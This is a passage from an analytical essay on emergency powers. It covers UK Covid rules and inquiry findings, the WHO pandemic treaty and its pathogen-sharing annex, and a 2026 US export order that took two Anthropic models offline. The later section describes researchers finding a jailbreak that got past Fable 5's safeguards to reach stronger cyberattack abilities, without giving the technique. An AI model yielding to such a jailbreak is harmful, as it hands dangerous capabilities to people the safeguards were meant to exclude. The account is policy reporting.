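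The effect on behavior was probably much smaller. Compliance was already slipping before the story broke, and Fancourt and colleagues found that the gap between England and the other two nations grew over the next three weeks. *Predictors of self-reported adherence to COVID-19 guidelines* (Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt, 2021), a later study of 51,600 adults, found only a small link between changes in a person's confidence in government and changes in how closely that person reported following the rules. If the link was that weak here too, a 0.4-point fall in confidence would hardly have changed the average person's behavior. Even so, governments had little besides public confidence to rely on. In Scotland, police took enforcement action against less than 0.5 percent of the population, so nearly everyone who obeyed did so without being made to.

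Trust also recovered for a time. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*, which followed people in England after the first wave, found that trust was lowest in the winter of 2020 and highest in the spring of 2021, when vaccinations were under way and restrictions were easing. Trust fell during political scandals, and even at its highest, fewer than half the participants trusted the government to control the virus.

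In November 2021 the press began to report parties held in Downing Street during the lockdowns. Police eventually made 126 referrals for fines, and Johnson and his finance minister, Rishi Sunak, were among those fined. Helen MacNamara, a senior official, told the inquiry she would find it hard to name one day when people in the building had followed the rules properly. In a YouGov poll, 46 percent of people said they were unlikely to follow restrictions over Christmas 2021, and 21 percent of that group gave the government's own rule-breaking as a reason. They made up about one in ten of all those polled, though some may have been using it as an excuse.

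### Checks in other countries

Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020), in *The Bound Executive*, surveyed more than 100 countries in the first months of the pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had played important roles in constraining national leaders. This counts against the idea they were testing, which scholars associate with Carl Schmitt, that nobody restrains an executive until the worst of an emergency is over. The British and American cases could suggest the same idea, but in April 2020 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service could not go on tracking infected people's phones unless parliament passed a law allowing it. That month a court in Malawi blocked a national lockdown after activists argued that it would leave the poor without food.

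The survey is good evidence against the claim that checks must disappear in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that the checks were adequate, because a legislature can take part without restraining anyone. Hungary's parliament, for example, voted in March 2020 to let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. The survey also covers a period when fear was high and many measures were new, and it does not measure whether the checks made people trust their governments more.

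### What the inquiries found

Hallett rejected the argument that the UK was wrong to lock down in March 2020. Her main criticism was that its governments did "too little, too late". Modeling suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). She also found that earlier and milder restrictions might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Ministers had the legal power to act quickly, since they had been issuing coronavirus regulations under the 1984 act since February 10. The delay came from their slow decisions, not from Parliament.

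Her later reports deal more with the people the rules harmed. In April 2026 she found that the decision to make vaccination compulsory for care workers was "political" and "not led by clinical advice", as The Independent's *Covid-19 inquiry latest* (2026) reported. In October she found that restrictions on care home visits had done "immense" harm, according to Marsden's *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (2026).

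New Zealand's inquiry reached a similar view of compulsion. According to the NZ Herald, its first report, in 2024, found that some vaccine requirements were too broad and lasted too long, and that the resulting loss of trust may have made the country less able to respond to another pandemic. The second report, in March 2026, examined what it called "very significant and far-reaching uses of government power". RNZ (2026) reported that Simeon Brown, a minister in the government that replaced Labour, said it showed Labour had ignored advice and could have ended restrictions earlier, though he had an obvious political interest in reading it that way.

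Hallett recommended that in the next emergency Parliament normally vote before new restrictions take effect, and that any urgent regulations expire after about two months. The UK Government (2026) agreed that sunset clauses can be useful but did not commit to using them. It left the choice of procedure to whichever government is in office, so in the middle of a crisis ministers would again decide how much scrutiny to accept. It promised to review the Civil Contingencies Act by March 2027.

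## The WHO Pandemic Agreement and the charge that it takes away sovereignty

National and state governments ordered the lockdowns of 2020, but some of the anger about them was directed at the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. The WHO's emergency power is modest. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of outside experts, and can then recommend measures such as screening travelers. Countries don't have to follow these recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them. The WHO first used this power in 2009, and critics soon accused it of serving vaccine makers.

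### The flu declaration of 2009

In April 2009 Margaret Chan, then the WHO's director-general, declared an emergency over H1N1, a new flu virus that had appeared in Mexico and the United States. On June 11 she announced a pandemic, saying she had taken advice from an emergency committee (Cohen and Carter, 2010, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*). The announcement was expensive because it triggered vaccine contracts that governments had signed in advance, according to *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide. A later study led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated roughly 280,000 deaths, comparable to an ordinary flu season, although most of the dead were under 65.

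The WHO kept the names of nearly all the committee's members secret during the pandemic. Cohen and Carter also reported that some experts who had prepared the WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had been paid by makers of antiviral drugs and vaccines. Chan refused to release the conflict-of-interest declarations from the meeting that launched one of the guidance documents, according to *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament who investigated the affair for the Council of Europe, called H1N1 "a pandemic that never really was", as Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* reported.

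Chan answered that secrecy protected the experts from commercial influence and that the members had welcomed it, according to IP-Watch's *WHO's Chan Responds to Allegations of Misconduct on Flu Pandemic* (2010). Lobbying was a real risk, but secrecy also kept outsiders from checking whether any of the experts already had ties to the companies. Some did, as emerged when the WHO published the names in August 2010. One member, the British epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, said those ties were irrelevant because the committee had advised only on the virus and the pandemic's stage, never on drugs or vaccines, according to People's Health Movement's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma*. This defense is weaker than it sounds, because the pandemic's stage triggered the contracts.

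A review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, spent a year on the case. It opened its plenary hearings to the press and had free access to the WHO's internal documents, according to the WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). But its independence was open to question at first, because its members included John Mackenzie, who had chaired the emergency committee under review. He resigned during the review, and the review committee interviewed him as a witness.

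Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response* reported that the Fineberg committee found "no evidence of malfeasance". According to a summary of press coverage from KFF, a health policy organization, the committee's draft report rejected the accusation that the WHO had exaggerated the danger to enrich vaccine companies. But the committee criticized the secrecy about names, the loose rules on conflicts of interest and the WHO's failure to explain clearly how severe the pandemic was. It also warned that the world was badly prepared for a worse pandemic.

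The WHO has named the members of later emergency committees, and its member states wrote this practice into the regulations in 2024. In 2011, the member states agreed on a framework for flu viruses, under which some manufacturers promise part of their pandemic vaccine production to a pool that the WHO distributes. Fineberg's committee had also recommended an emergency fund, but he said in 2014 that he knew of no steps towards one, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*. The WHO created the fund in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

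### Two instruments after Covid-19

The first of the two reforms that followed Covid-19 amended the International Health Regulations. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's members, adopted the amendments by consensus on June 1, 2024, and they took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025. They create a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the director-general must find that a disease is spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing serious social or economic disruption, and that it requires a coordinated international response. For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough. The amendments also set up a committee of member countries and a way of coordinating funds to help poorer countries build their defenses. They did not change the definition of the WHO's recommendations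 as "non-binding advice".

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a new treaty, on May 20, 2025. It obliges countries to plan for outbreaks, watch for new diseases, strengthen their health systems and cooperate on research and supplies. Qualifications such as "subject to the availability of resources" soften most of these duties. The body that helps countries carry out the treaty can only make recommendations and cannot punish anyone. Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree, and once a country has been a party for two years, it can give a year's notice of leaving. Matthew Kavanagh, a health policy scholar at Georgetown University, thinks rich countries weakened some important parts of the treaty, making those parts closer to suggestions than requirements, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

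Diplomats had hoped to adopt the agreement without a vote, but Slovakia insisted on one in committee. The committee approved the text 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions and 46 countries absent, as Third World Network's *WHO* (2025) reported. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025).

### The claims and the texts

Opponents were calling both instruments a power grab years before governments finished them. Elon Musk wrote in March 2023 that countries should not cede authority to the WHO, and the current director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that they were not doing so. In July 2025 the US health department said the amended regulations would let the WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The table compares the main claims with the adopted texts.

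| Claim | What the texts provide | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The WHO could order lockdowns or vaccine mandates | The agreement denies it this authority, and its recommendations under the regulations are not binding | False |
| The WHO would force people to carry digital health passes | The regulations allow travel health documents on paper or in digital form | False |
| The WHO would control national health policy | Countries keep the right to make their own laws, but must plan for outbreaks, report them and justify strict travel restrictions | Mostly false |
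| Rules could bind a country without a vote in its legislature | Changes to the regulations bind every country that does not reject them in time | Largely true |
| The WHO would take a fifth of a country's vaccines | Manufacturers that join the scheme would have to offer about 20 percent of their output in a pandemic | Partly true |

Under Article 22, nothing in the agreement gives the WHO's staff, including the director-general, any authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies (full text in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025). The article lists travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns as examples of measures they cannot impose.

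Some of the false claims began as accurate descriptions of proposals that failed. In 2022 governments submitted more than 300 amendments to the regulations. One would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of the WHO's recommendations, and another would have committed countries to following them. Negotiators dropped both, but warnings about them kept circulating after the final text was public. The proposals came from member governments, so they are poor evidence that WHO officials were seeking power.

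The complaint about consent is the strongest of the five. Under the WHO's 1946 constitution, changes to the regulations take effect for every country that doesn't object, and countries had only ten months to reject the 2024 amendments. The rule exists so that one slow parliament can't hold up protection against disease. In the United States, it meant that a president could accept new international duties by doing nothing, without a Senate vote. The Pandemic Agreement requires clearer consent, because it binds only countries that ratify it, and later amendments bind only those that accept them. The exception is for annexes on procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters, where the parties may decide that a country is bound unless it objects within six months. The scope of this exception would depend largely on what the parties classified as technical.

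The events of 2009 also suggest that a government can give an international body great influence over its decisions without giving it any legal power. The clause in Article 22 does not address this subtler worry. The WHO had no authority to make France buy vaccines, but its pandemic declaration committed governments to large purchases because they had written it into their own contracts. The remedy is mostly domestic, since each government decides what a WHO declaration will trigger at home.

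### Whether the clause changed any minds

A version of the clause was in the public draft from October 2023. In May 2024, all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden to reject both instruments, partly on grounds of sovereignty. The US health department made its claim about lockdowns two months after the Assembly adopted the agreement with the clause in it. That claim was about the regulations, but they gave the WHO no power over lockdowns either.

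At the vote in May 2025, Slovakia still complained that negotiators had ignored proposals to protect national sovereignty. Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, notes that Slovakia had not raised its objections during the years of negotiation. Italy said it abstained because states' sovereignty in public health needed to be reaffirmed, although the agreement already affirms it. Russia complained of attempts to make the treaty a tool of coercion.

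Some of the 11 countries that abstained did so for reasons other than sovereignty. Poland had not finished its domestic review, and Paraguay found the responsibilities and financing unclear. Iran thought the text was too weak because it did not guarantee poorer countries access to medicines and technology.

No survey seems to have measured opinion before and after the clause appeared, so the evidence is mostly how politicians behaved, and hardly any prominent opponent changed position. People who distrust the WHO's motives have little reason to be reassured by a promise in a WHO treaty. The clause may still have helped governments that already wanted the treaty to defend it at home. No country voted against the treaty, which suggests that few governments believed they were handing over control of their health policy.

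### Rejections and withdrawals

The United States formally rejected the amended regulations on July 18, 2025, a day before the deadline. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the amendments were vague and would expand the WHO's authority. They were right that, without a rejection, the amendments would have bound the United States even after it left the organization. Italy and Israel also rejected the amendments. Austria took the much milder step of lodging an objection to give its parliament time to consider them. No country has yet made a reservation to the Pandemic Agreement, because countries do that when they sign or ratify it. The text allows reservations that do not defeat its purpose.

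President Trump had ordered the American withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. In the order, he blamed the organization for mishandling Covid-19, failing to reform, yielding to political pressure from member states and charging the United States too much. The order also ended American participation in the talks on the agreement. The withdrawal took effect on January 22, 2026, with about $260 million in American dues unpaid. Sovereignty was only part of the American case, and the complaints about the WHO's performance should be judged separately. Many of the WHO's supporters agree, for example, that it was too deferential to China in the first weeks of 2020.

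Argentina announced its withdrawal from the WHO in February 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. President Javier Milei's spokesman said Argentines would not let an international organization interfere in their sovereignty, and cited the country's long lockdown. But Milei's predecessor, Alberto Fernández, had ordered that lockdown under Argentine law.

These withdrawals are backlash by the definition in section 1, since both governments left the institution instead of trying to change its decisions. They also cost the WHO money. It cut its proposed budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the remaining members agreed to raise their membership fees by 20 percent. Kavanagh said that because the US administration seemed intent on dismantling global public health work, its absence from the last stage of the treaty talks might be "the best-case scenario" if other countries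 could agree.

### Samples in return for vaccines

The other governments still disagree about whether a central part of the treaty is fair. Vaccine makers need samples of a new virus, or at least its genetic sequence. The countries where new diseases appear are often poor, and they have seen others profit from what they shared. Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. That dispute led to the flu framework of 2011. When South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries responded with travel bans. By the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in Africa were fully vaccinated.

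The Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing system, or PABS, is meant to turn this into an exchange. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that take part would sign binding contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each would give the WHO rapid access to about 20 percent of the vaccines, drugs and tests it was producing, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute them according to risk and need.

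Article 12 of the agreement fixes these shares but leaves the working rules, including the definition of a "participating manufacturer", to an annex. African countries had wanted a higher percentage and accepted 20 percent as a first step. Under Article 31, the agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. This protects developing countries from committing to monitor and report diseases before they know what they will get in return. The missing annex also gave some support to Slovakia's complaint that the treaty was legally incomplete, whatever its other motives.

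Developing countries also invoke sovereignty in this dispute. The resolution adopting the agreement reaffirms states' sovereign rights over their own biological resources (WHO, 2025), and developing countries rely on that principle to set terms for the use of their samples. Critics in richer countries instead invoke sovereignty to keep the WHO out of their domestic policy.

### When a company should have to sign

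Much of the argument is about timing. Developing countries want users to register and accept a binding contract before getting a sample or sequence. They fear that companies will have no reason to sign once the data are public. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), a Third World Network report on the Assembly of May 2026, quotes Namibia's warning about a text that makes sharing pathogens a duty and sharing benefits optional: "we will have written inequity into international law with our own hands." Pakistan rejected both anonymous access to sequences and a proposed hybrid system with open and closed routes. African countries argued that it would be too late to act once companies have patented products.

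The Africa Group has also proposed what it calls a federated model (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Countries or regions would keep control of the samples and data. Before using them, a manufacturer would need a data agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

Richer countries with large drug industries resist parts of this. Norway wants better access for poor countries but also conditions in which companies will keep doing research. Japan warned that without industry's support the agreement would be "a castle in the air", and Switzerland has called for voluntary approaches to sharing benefits. There is good evidence for their concern about speed. Chinese scientists released the Covid-19 genome without conditions in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled its vaccine's design within days.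 If researchers had first needed to negotiate a contract, the delay could have led to more deaths. But a standard contract that companies sign before any outbreak would avoid most of that delay, and many developing countries are asking for roughly this.

A more awkward objection comes from James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for cheaper medicines and has no interest in protecting drug companies. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that controlling access to pathogens gives countries little leverage, because a company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. He adds that tracing whether a company used a particular sequence may be impractical, and that restrictions would hinder scientists who need to work together. He would impose the duty to share when a company seeks approval for its product or sells it, because governments have real power over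 manufacturers then.

Pakistan partly answers this by arguing that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. Love is still probably right about leverage, at least once a virus has spread to several countries. But the approvals and sales that matter most to companies are in rich countries, so his alternative would make poor countries depend on the governments that are now reluctant to bind their manufacturers. The American withdrawal makes this harder because the United States would have no duty under the treaty to make companies such as Pfizer and Moderna share anything. Those companies could still sign contracts with the WHO themselves.

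### From the missed deadline to May 2027

Negotiators missed their deadline to finish the annex for the May 2026 Assembly. The Assembly gave them until May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026 if they finished sooner, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026) reported that a round of talks in July brought no breakthrough.

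Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that delegates at the September round were coming to accept two ways of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, a regularly updated list and a risk assessment for new ones. They still disagreed about whether the definition should include anything else. Many richer countries wanted governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen. Others wanted to assess the risk first, arguing that scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote animal populations that pose no immediate danger to people.

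Delegates also disagreed about outbreaks that are serious but fall short of a pandemic. Some richer countries wanted access to the pathogens that cause them without promising vaccines or drugs at that stage. During the talks, health authorities were fighting an Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A country facing such an emergency needs medicines for its own outbreak, and may gain little from a promise that applies only if the disease spreads around the world. One delegate from a developing country said that governments could not accept a duty to share pathogens as long as others refused to share benefits early.

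Patnaik (2026) complained in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* that journalists could not attend these talks. Governments may bargain more freely in private. But the Fineberg committee had opened its hearings to the press in 2010 partly because secrecy had damaged trust in the WHO. Closed talks are a greater risk for a treaty that people already suspect of hiding something than for most treaties.

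The ninth round, from November 2 to 13, ended without a deal, though the mood had improved. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had helped lead the talks on the main agreement, returned for the round. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported significant progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March, so they will not use the option of a special session in 2026. Member states repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

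Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May, 60 countries must ratify the Pandemic Agreement before it takes effect. The WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 ratifications and took effect 21 months after it was adopted. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after the WHO declared the Covid-19 emergency. The Assembly has urged countries to act on the agreement's provisions voluntarily if a pandemic starts before it takes effect.

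## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Governments have spent years negotiating the Pandemic Agreement, and it still binds nobody. The US Commerce Department acted much faster on June 12, 2026, when it ended worldwide access to two Anthropic models within hours by sending the company a letter. It relied on export controls, which require people to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information to foreign countries or foreign persons. Officials had used these controls on AI chips for years, but never to cut off an AI model that the public was already using.

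### Mythos and the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that people had missed for decades, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and let only the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and technology companies test it, in a program called Project Glasswing.

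The administration had promised to free AI companies from regulation and had no settled process for deciding whether such a model was safe to release. In May, the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said the White House was studying a security review before release and likened it to the approval of new drugs (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

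On June 2, President Trump signed a much milder order, Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". (A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time.) Agencies also had 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government.

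Section 3(c) of the order also provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Licensing means that an activity is forbidden until an authority permits it. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, reports that some commentators welcomed the light touch, some feared a first step towards stricter rules, and others thought a voluntary review was too weak for the danger.

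### June 9 to June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stricter ones. Uren (2026) explains in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that worked for every kind of request would in effect give anyone with Fable 5 access to Mythos 5.

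On Thursday evening Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified "national security threat", but Anthropic left them up.

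In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed an individual license to provide either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, gave no reasons, and set no end date beyond "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

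In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. The restriction therefore covered a French engineer in Paris, a French student in Boston and many of Anthropic's own staff. Americans could lawfully have kept their access, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but it is hard to see how a company could have sorted its users by nationality on a Friday evening. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. A similar order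 in future might therefore cut off only foreigners.

### The "is informed" letter

An agency normally publishes a draft and takes public comments before making a new rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can avoid that delay with an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a particular company that it now needs a license for a particular item. The bureau had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China. Speed and secrecy make sense in those cases, because a public warning would give Chinese buyers time to stock up. But because the June 12 order also came in a confidential letter, outside lawyers could only guess at its legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

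*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, gives the fullest legal analysis. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet he applied it to foreigners of every nationality, and did not say which military-intelligence use the models made possible. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. This is the stretching of an old statute that section 1 describes, except that the public learned of the new reading within days because the product stopped working.

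### Whether using a model is an export

A Fable 5 user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the servers. So it is unclear what, if anything, Anthropic exports.

The government could argue in two ways that there was an export. A company exports a controlled technology when it sends the technology abroad. It also makes a "deemed export" when it releases the technology to a foreign national in the United States, because the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Under either argument, the government has to show that answering a user's questions gives the user the technology itself.

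The Harvard Law Review essay calls this "a considerable stretch". In 2016 the bureau explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that the mere possibility of access is not enough. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The essay also draws a comparison with ordinary software, which programmers write as source code and computers run in a converted form called object code. With enough work, an engineer can reconstruct much of the source code from the object code, but the regulations still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

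The government's best counterargument concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough access lets a rival copy the technology, access starts to look like release. But a rival can also copy a program from its object code, and the regulations exempt object code.

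Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggests that some of a model's answers might be controlled "technology" if they contain information necessary to develop something export law already covers, such as tools for cyberattacks. That could justify controlling dangerous answers, but it could justify blocking every answer, including help with a cover letter, only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the parties disputed. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which many members presumably thought existing law did not cover.

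The law is clearest for the weights, since giving them to a foreign national probably is a release. But the foreign nationals with access to the weights were Anthropic employees. Nobody had accused them of anything, and the company may have needed some of them to fix the problem.

Anthropic did not sue, and no court settled the question while the order was in force. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. HSF Kramer advises companies in the same position to consider whether negotiation would get a faster and better result than a lawsuit. This advice is sensible for a company, but if every company follows it, judges will rarely examine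 the power.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue on June 23, after its Canadian staff lost access. It argued that no statute authorized the order and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. According to Rasser, that doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the president's emergency tariffs. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and courts often dismiss challenges to orders that no longer apply.

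### Two accounts of the danger

The administration never published its evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of its case in a post on X the day after the order. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the cyber abilities of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reported his claim that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quoted a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

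Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique was narrow and had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had never promised perfect safeguards, and it warned that no company could release a new model if the government recalled models over findings like this.

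At the end of June, Anthropic reported that it had tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and in the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do so too, including some much older ones. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and both Amazon and the government had the report and could have contradicted it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

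The public evidence favors Anthropic on the technical question but is more mixed on its conduct. In less than three weeks, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refuses harmless requests more often. This supports Sacks's claim that officials were asking for something possible. It also suggests that a demand for a fix, with a deadline, might have been enough.

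The two sides also disagree about what happened in the days before the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given several warnings of the June 9 release date and that nobody in government objected. Uren cites an official who said the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic had declined. Without a written record, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

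### The earlier quarrel with the Pentagon

Many people suspected that the danger was a pretext, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted terms that let it use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that firms using its models could no longer do business with the department. Emil Michael, one of his senior officials, called Amodei a liar with "a god-complex". Anthropic challenged the label in court, and Rozenshtein considers it legally dubious.

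Hegseth did not help the government's case in June when he publicly celebrated the export order while Sacks was denying that it had any link to the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth wrote that every day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the same administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

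There is also decent evidence that the order was not retaliation. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the government lifted the order after 18 days, and by then it had also asked Anthropic's main rival to hold back a model. Nothing published so far proves retaliation, the charge about motive from section 1, but the government had no good way to disprove it either. Officials can defend a decision by pointing to the published standard they applied, but Lutnick had cited no standard and given no reasons, so people judged the order by what they already thought of the administration.

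### How the order ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Lutnick let the company provide Mythos 5 to an approved list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He wrote that he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked until June 30, when the department withdrew the controls on both models. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

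As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power for testing. A dispute about one flaw in one product therefore led to commitments covering models that did not yet exist. Anthropic says it had already been working towards much of this, but it made the promises while its best models were off the market.

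Foreign users had no part in these talks, although the order was aimed at them. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. As with the 2001 authorization, many of the people affected could not vote against the officials who used the power, but this time they can choose another supplier. Five Democratic senators later wrote that the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory, already under American export restrictions, roughly doubled after the order.

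### OpenAI's preview and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, in late June. On June 26 it instead released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and no export order forced it to wait. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "Bad news." On July 8, twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

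The executive order's 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework fell at the start of August. The administration reportedly finished the framework on time but did not publish it, so the public could not read the terms of the process developers would be volunteering for.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already objected to the lack of explanation. On June 18 they sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence use, whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and whether it had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked who in the administration decided when the models could return.

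In a letter on August 3 (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), the senators accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, and asked how a company could present its own evidence or appeal. They also asked for the legal basis for any change to a model that officials request while the company faces an export control. This question is central because a company is not fully free to refuse a request from officials who took a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier.

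### De facto licensing

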